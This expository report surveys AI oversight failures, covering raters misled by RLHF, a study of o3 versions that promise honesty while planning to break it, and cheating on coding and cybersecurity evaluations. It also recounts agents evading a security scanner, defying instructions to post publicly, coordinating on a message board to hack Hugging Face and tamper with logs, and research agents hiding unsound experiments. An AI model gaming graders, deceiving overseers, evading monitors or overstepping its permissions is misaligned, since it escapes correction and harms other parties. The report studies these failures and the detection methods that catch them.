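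These examples are deliberately tiny, and real raters differ from the idealized one. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions about human judgment generous. They also find that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent tends to behave would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing the log. She could work out how often it hides failures and discount its clean logs. Real raters lack that knowledge, since they are usually evaluating the agent to find out how it behaves.

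Engineers could instead try to correct for what the rater can't see. In four simulated versions of these examples, standard RLHF always produced the wrong behavior. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best behavior in three, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck. It failed when the agent could hide CUDA errors and the rater's suspicion was 50%. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so engineers can't determine from the ratings how much the rater minds the suppression. The method also requires knowing what raters believe, which engineers rarely do.

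### Models that follow what the grader rewards

The agent in those examples needs no concept of a rater, because training alone can shape its habits. But recent models sometimes reason explicitly about the *grader*, the process that scores their outputs. A model that does the task well and one that aims only for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader.

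Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI-safety organization Apollo Research, tested whether a model had learned to pursue the task or the grader's verdict. Its graders were automated rather than human, so it did not test RLHF directly.

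The team made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The contrast matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that its developers like it too.

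Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. They could finish the task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and made the promise while planning to break it. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had to falsify figures in a regulatory report or face negative consequences.

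The late version broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before reading any of the documents about completion, so those documents did not cause its dishonesty. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by the same team, points out that this creates a difficulty for safety tests, since a model that keeps its word because it thinks somebody is grading honesty may stop when the grading changes or ends. If an overseer's test led the late version to expect such a grader, she might see something like the 9% rate, while users elsewhere got the 87% rate.

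These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the rates do not describe the model OpenAI released. The upward trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also have changed the model in unintended ways, although the method mostly identified loyalties correctly when the researchers tested it on models whose loyalties were known. For harmless matters of coding style, sensitivity to the grader clearly grew on some tasks, but the growth was uncertain on others.

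Other evidence suggests that o3 is not unusual. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader, though the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Awareness is weaker evidence than a change in behavior, but the finding means that reading a model's written reasoning will miss some of these cases.

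### AI help for human raters

If raters can't check an answer unaided, another AI could help them, but the form of the help matters. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares debate with consultancy. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of human judges and corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate, much as the polished arguments did in the reading experiment. The debate result is the most encouraging recent one for human raters, and it is directly relevant here because the judges began with beliefs of their own that an AI could have exploited.

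Companies would like to save money by replacing the human judge with an AI, but the evidence that debate helps is weaker for AI judges. The same paper found that the effect of debate on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements to declines. Panels of AI judges were no better overall. In panels of copies of one model, wrong positions appeared to be at least as persuasive as right ones.

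*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker AI judge. Debate produced more accurate labels than consultancy in three of them. In the other two, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 percentage points, neither distinguishable from chance. Where debate helped, it mostly reduced false positives, the error that RLHF had increased in human raters. One-sided explanations helped judges recognize correct answers but also led them to endorse more wrong ones. Debate was most useful when the critic was much better than the judge at telling whether an answer was right, so it offers less protection when no capable critic is available.

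An AI's help can also mislead people who would have been right alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) considers having an AI check the facts it is confident about and people check the rest. The AI was significantly less accurate than people on the cases left to them, so showing them its opinion could mislead them. Its search results and quotations might still help them, even when its conclusion was wrong.

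*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two items on which this kind of harm occurred. On each item, all three unassisted raters were right and all three assisted raters were wrong. One item was a yes-or-no question related to a financial trade. The unassisted raters answered "no," with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. The assisted raters saw a short argument for each answer and all chose "yes," with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%. The AI's confidence on that item was low enough for an automatic system to pass it to a person, who would have answered correctly only without the AI's help. The two items were chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how often assistance misleads raters.

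A rater also needs more than accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Once her judgments become a training reward, the model can learn what persuades her, even after a debate. In a study by Wen and colleagues, programmers accepted 30% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 48% afterwards. A trial of assisted raters would therefore have to measure their accuracy again after a model had trained on their judgments.

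## Coding and security agents whose cheating can be scored as success

Companies use automatic tests to train and evaluate agents that write software or look for security flaws. Unlike human raters, these tests can't be swayed by a persuasive argument, but they usually check only the result. An agent may reach that result by *cheating*, which means gaining a score by a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow. Engineers also call this reward hacking.

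### How a shortcut earns the same mark as a solution

In a typical coding test, the agent gets a description of the program it should write, a computer to work on and a set of rules. When it submits its work, a scoring program runs hidden tests and records 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. An agent that broke the rules to get the answer may submit the same code as one that worked it out, and both would then get a 1. The difference shows only in the *transcript*, the full record of the agent's steps, of which there may be hundreds. The scoring program does not read the transcript.

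Training on such a score reinforces shortcuts that work. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In one training task described in the report, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI later found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

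Rules against cheating are not always easy to write. OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees is finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which is often good practice for a programmer at work.

Scoring can encourage cheating even when somebody checks for it. Suppose an agent has failed to solve a task honestly. If it admits this, it gets 0. If it cheats, it gets 1 when the check misses it and 0 when the check catches it. The agent then loses nothing by cheating, however good the check is. Now add a penalty c for getting caught, and let d be the chance of detection. Cheating is worth

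(1 − d) − cd

which is below zero only when d is above 1/(1 + c). A penalty as large as the reward deters cheating if the check catches more than half of it, and a penalty nine times as large does so if the check catches more than a tenth.

The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had no such penalty, according to an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two coauthors. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports their finding that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behavior. But a penalty also has a drawback, because an agent can avoid it either by not cheating or by lowering d, and training rewards both.

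### Three estimates from one evaluation

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones.

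Cheating makes the estimate depend on bookkeeping. In this invented example, an agent attempts ten tasks of each length.

| Time a person needs | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 70% on 4-hour tasks to 40% on 16-hour tasks, reaching 50% at about 10 hours. If the evaluator discards runs with cheating, the rate falls to 50% at about 22 hours, but only four of the longest runs remain. If cheating counts as success, the rate never drops below 70%, so the 50% horizon is longer than the longest task in the test.

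METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol spread out in the same way.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle estimate's interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, because discarding the runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been the most informative. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

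Counting runs with cheating as failures underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The estimate could still be too high if METR missed other cheating and scored it as success. Discarding the runs where METR found cheating probably overestimates the model's ability, since an agent has most reason to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise do.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one case the model obtained information about a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

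METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable. Because of the cheating, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. It concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

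### What a monitor found in security tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models try to cheat on cybersecurity tests. In these tests, an agent has to find a "flag," a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The agent is supposed to break into the target, but the rules limit which systems it may attack and how. The tests use the flag as a proxy for the skill needed to get it.

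The five models named in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, all attempted to cheat some of the time without being prompted to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, gives AISI's rates as 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. He calls the rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 similarly high and says OpenAI's models consistently cheated more than Anthropic's, which would put Claude Opus 4.7's rate below the other four or close to Mythos Preview's.

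AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how often they cheat. It infers that training details matter a good deal, which is encouraging to the extent that developers control them.

To find the cheating, AISI had another language model read each transcript and label both the whole run and individual actions. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because it misses some, AISI treats the detected rates as lower bounds. For example, if the monitor caught 70% of cheating runs, a detected rate of 12.6% would mean a true rate of 18%.

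METR's experience suggests that even a cheating rate this low can ruin a measurement if the cheating occurs on the few tasks that distinguish the strongest models from one another.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. They did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called it permitted. AISI says these models may have sincerely misunderstood the rules rather than lied.

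The models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write while working, also gave incomplete evidence of cheating. They often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and it seldom wrote anything before actions the monitor labeled as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

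One attempt was discovered through a security alert, without the monitor. AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually used a service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which triggered the alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI also has people read transcripts for the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in them. AISI would report the same thing if a model had fooled both the monitor and the readers. It worries most about fields where success is hard to verify, such as safety research by AI agents, where there is no flag to check.

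### When a fall in cheating is good news

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt. OpenAI had found incidents by monitoring internal use and shared them, and METR reasoned that a company able to catch these would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. It particularly credited OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought. A model penalized for bad intentions it writes down may learn to stop writing them down.

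By the same reasoning, METR would become more worried if a future model showed far less misbehavior. It already had some grounds for suspicion, because OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior, and METR saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment.

The difficulty is that nobody observes the true rate of cheating. What an overseer sees is

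detected rate = true rate × share detected

Suppose the detected rate of cheating falls from 12% to 3%. If the monitor has caught 80% of cheating all along, the true rate has fallen from 15% to under 4%. But the true rate may have stayed at 15% while the share detected fell from 80% to 20%. An overseer who sees only the detected rate can't tell which happened.

To tell them apart, she needs an estimate of the share detected that does not come from the monitor itself. She could get one from two checks that rely on different evidence, such as a monitor that reads transcripts and a search of the network's own records. Suppose the first finds 60 cheating runs, the second finds 50, and 30 runs are on both lists. The second check caught half of the runs the first found. If it catches half of all cheating, there were about 100 cases.

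After an update, the two checks find only 12 and 10. If 6 runs are on both lists, the second check still catches about half, so the total has dropped to about 20 and the agents really are behaving better. If just one run is on both lists, the second check now catches about one in twelve. The total is then about 120, which means the agents cheat as much as before and hide it better. (A single overlapping run is weak evidence, so a real comparison would need larger numbers.)

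This method fails if agents learn to hide from both checks in the same runs. The overlap among the cases still caught would stay high, so the estimate would fall along with the detected rate.

Any agent that passes an impossible task must have cheated, so such tasks can reveal cheating without a monitor. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test its agents were taking before the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who knew for certain which tasks were impossible could count passes on them. The count would miss failed attempts to cheat, and an agent that recognized a task as a trap might not cheat on it.

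How the developer lowered the rate also matters. A monitor's verdicts are weak evidence once they have served as a training reward, just as human approval is after RLHF. OpenAI's plans after the attack include wider use of reward models that discourage misbehavior during training. If visible cheating then falls, the drop will be consistent with both explanations. A separate monitor that OpenAI kept out of training would help decide between them, as would tests that change what a model believes about its grader, like those Højmark and colleagues ran on o3.

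METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyze the training data. Audits of a model's internal activity might also help.

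### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

Two episodes at OpenAI in 2026 show how much the outcome depends on who sees the evidence. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the one that went better. The company had given some staff access to an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was clearly capable, having disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Staff then saw behavior that OpenAI's existing safety tests had not captured.

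In one case the model was working on a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the benchmark's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a way past restrictions that had made earlier models give up.

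This was a success by the task's measure. The model had found a real improvement, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already read it.

In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, it got past the scanner in a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. It described what it was doing in its reasoning and in comments to the user.

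OpenAI paused internal access. Staff turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. They also built a monitor that follows the whole transcript and can halt a session until the user reviews it. When they replayed a small set of the earlier situations with these safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be low severity. The company then restored limited access. By 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks.

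This account comes only from OpenAI and does not give dates for the pause or the return. But events unfolded the way an off switch is supposed to allow. People watching a single system in limited use saw the behavior and recognized that it violated plain instructions, and the company stopped the model. The model had also made the violation easy to recognize by posting in public and explaining its workaround.

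### The message board that staff saw in May

On the day OpenAI published that post, its security staff were finding evidence of a much more serious failure. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists as a main takeaway that OpenAI had been unaware of the break-in.

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed. It asked for the file in a note left on an internal service that supplies software packages to the agents' separate computers. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board.

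OpenAI's technical report gives most of what is known about who at the company saw this and when.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The board stayed in use |
| 27 June | Security responders traced suspicious activity on the internal network to ExploitGym agents and their board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
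| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the package service | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and added restrictions; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed an attack the day before | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to credentials that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken | They stopped ExploitGym and began to contain the agents |

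The first known sighting came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and almost eight weeks before OpenAI stopped the evaluation. The June decision came two weeks before the attack. OpenAI then shut down the workloads of the model family involved by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this record as missed warnings and a failure to act on them. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

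The June decision is easier to understand given that the agents' job in ExploitGym was to find and exploit security flaws. Some activity that looked like an attack was normal there, so an alarm was weaker evidence of a problem than it would have been elsewhere in the company. But the responders had also learned that the agents were communicating and moving through the network, which was not part of the test.

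In early July, staff noticed a problem and acted within a day, but they treated it as a flaw in the package service. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the message board, repaired the flaw by 6 July and believed it had fixed the problem. The technical report says that incident response leaders did not yet grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. Both accounts may be true if the people who cleaned up the service did not pass on what the messages meant.

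The repair did not change the agents. Some had been trained while the first board was available, and on 8 July they found a new way to leave notes in the same service. OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had initially understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only afterwards as the result of models resorting to bad strategies for hard tasks.

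### What outside investigators and later findings add

OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The dates they give run from 26 June to 13 July, while OpenAI defines the incident itself as the week from 7 July. They studied the agents rather than the company's response, so the evidence on what staff saw in May comes from OpenAI.

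Their findings do show how much activity the July repair failed to prevent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new board. Within four hours, agents developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's report places more emphasis on the agents' search for the answers online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and Hugging Face was a means to that end.

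Almost all of the discussion on the board was about tasks that may have had no honest solution. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

In one respect, the episode supports METR's argument about visible misbehavior. The agents were highly explicit about their deception in their chain of thought, so anyone who read it could have recognized the problem. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers rather than the automatic grader, and none of the tampering it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

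But few people were reading it. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of chains of thought on staff who used models for coding, and monitored research workloads such as ExploitGym less closely. The monitoring that reassured METR in June therefore gave little protection in the part of the company where the attack began. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it has an interest in a favorable estimate and designed the system knowing what had happened.

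People outside OpenAI have since found more, including signs of activity before the May sighting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report from September, describes evidence found by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. Agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity looked like a search for weaknesses, though they saw no sign of a breach that day. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event. Its August report mentions an agent that used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, but describes this as a search for a file.

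Another group of agents had been using a dormant German programming wiki since 24 May. Its moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and, having no reason to suspect AI agents, took them for spam. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the agents discussed ways to cheat in tests. The moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages, removing about 100 a day while the agents created 400. The activity stopped on 22 June, and Willison presumes this was because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI stopped these agents five days before on-call staff let another group continue.

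On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims, and ignoring signs is a different failure from missing them. The published record supports the claim that OpenAI's leaders missed the signs in July, but the on-call staff in June knew about the board and decided not to stop the agents.

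OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Under the plan OpenAI published in August, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

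On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert of that kind would stop the evaluation by default, and continuing would require a sufficient reason. This default makes sense because an unnecessary pause only wastes some computing time, while a missed attack can damage another company. The rule still depends on an alert being raised. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of their agents' malicious activity on RubyGems, a public software repository, only after an outside group had found it.

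## AI research agents whose papers hide unsound experiments

Whether a research agent's paper is sound depends on many earlier choices that its readers never see, whereas another program can check the output of an agent that hunts for a flag or repairs a program.

### From hypothesis to paper

Most research agents work on machine learning, where they can run the experiments on a computer. After a user describes a problem, the agent proposes a hypothesis, writes code, trains and tests models, and writes up the results. It also picks datasets, decides how to measure success and chooses which attempts to report. Readers can't tell from the paper alone whether it left any out.

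When an agent tries many methods and reports only the best, its result may be due to chance. Suppose it tries 20 methods that guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Each should score about 50%, but the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. A single guessing method would score that high only about 4% of the time, so a paper that mentions only the best method makes luck look like a discovery. Human researchers do this too, but an agent can make another 20 attempts much more easily.

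### A test with a known ceiling

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for unsound experiments in the work of two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each example is a row of colored shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in the fourth position. The systems had to develop a method for predicting whether a row would be accepted.

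The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the verdicts in the test data. Even a method that has learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something went wrong.

The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory each carried out 20 projects. Neither trained its models on the test answers, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four projects. In those four and one other, it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two projects and disclosed it in neither paper. One of those two papers reported 66%, below the ceiling of 70%, so the score did not look suspicious and the substitution could be found only in the project's records.

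Shah presented the findings at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026), which reposted the start of a news story from *Science*, describes the fault as "making up data." NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* goes further, reporting that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper supports a milder account, in which Agent Laboratory gave faster training or prototyping in its logs as the reason for inventing the dataset. But a score of 100% on undisclosed data misleads readers whatever the motive.

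In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which attempt to pursue or report. Good practice is to choose by performance on training and validation data, and to use the test data once, at the end. The researchers took five attempts from each project, ranked them from best to worst, and then reversed only the test scores, so that the best attempt appeared to have the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same attempt. The table shows how often each system chose the best and worst attempts in 200 trials.

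| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst attempt about half the time once it had the best test score.

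Other choices were merely arbitrary. When Agent Laboratory picked from 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. When The AI Scientist v2 had the best previous scores on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% otherwise. The researchers found no sign that either system picked the more flattering of two metrics.

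The study covers only two systems, and one of them, The AI Scientist v2, wrote its code with o3-mini, an old model by 2026 standards. The rates may not apply to newer agents, but a paper still omits most of the work behind it.

### What the logs add

Luo and colleagues next tested how well an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults. They assembled 200 projects for each of four kinds of fault, half of them faulty, and inserted some of the rarer faults by hand.

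| Evidence available | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Access to the logs and code improved its detection of every kind of fault. For example, the share of projects caught reporting only their best results rose from 32% to 67%.

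In practice, most papers might be sound, which would make the auditor's flags less reliable. If 100 out of 1,000 papers were faulty, the auditor with full records would catch 78 and wrongly flag 270 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. That is good enough to decide which papers a person should examine first, but far too unreliable for rejecting papers automatically. The study did not test whether human auditors would do better.

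The developers largely accepted the criticism. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems come with warnings that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, said that he and his colleagues do not advocate publishing the output as it is. This advice is sensible, but following it takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. NDTV points out that researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step.

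### What experts saw in two candid papers

A paper can also disclose everything and still be unsound. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

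The agents handled the engineering without help. They repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case before the final draft. One reviewer praised the honest account of limitations in the paper he reviewed.

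That paper was about detecting when a model that analyzes tables becomes inaccurate because the data has changed. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this step "a huge leap." He also recognized that the alternative the agent recommended was either an existing method or part of another. A reader who did not know those methods could easily have thought it was new.

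The other paper was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute noticed that this could be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will probably use more cheerful words, even if its behavior hasn't changed in any deeper way. He also noted that the paper lacked a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions, which would have helped show whether the measured effects were specific to the traits.

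The agents' own AI reviewer had raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Africa found the resulting prose so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. A more lenient AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

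Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Still, when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the failures recurred.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports similar evidence from chemistry. Researchers examined each step of 619 laboratory-reasoning tasks and found that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them and used contradictory evidence to change their output in only 26%.

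Ordinary peer review would not reliably catch such faults. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, just as an agent can run many experiments and report only the lucky results.

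### When the research is about safety

A bad paper that concludes a new AI model is safe could persuade the developer to deploy the model, and would then give an overseer a reason to leave it running. This is more harmful than a bad paper about tables of data, which mostly wastes its readers' time.

*Alignment research* tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and some AI companies hope to hand much of it to AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of doing so safely but could fail in many ways. He is particularly interested in whether people can evaluate the work, and is most optimistic about research they can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. He hopes that AI could do much of this research first, and that the results would help people safely automate the rest, which is more conceptual.

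A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that this puts safety at a lasting disadvantage. Developers can check progress in AI capabilities against fairly objective outcomes such as revenue, but they have to judge alignment themselves and may get it wrong. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from deploying a dangerous one.

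Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could go badly wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. Their main concern is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to pursue hidden goals. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect tests, decide how much each one shows and combine the results. Training agents on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, as happened with the persuasive answers discussed earlier.

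Even correct studies can mislead when combined. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes a certain kind of study, while an unsafe one passes half the time. If the model passes ten independent studies, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case an unsafe model would pass every time. The probability that the model is unsafe is then

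(0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 9%

More studies based on the same theory would barely reduce it. This mistake is easier to make with agents because they can produce many studies quickly, and copies of one model are likely to share assumptions.

### Ten failures that researchers could measure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for Carlsmith's optimism. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known problems in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method had about 30 minutes to train the model on one processor.

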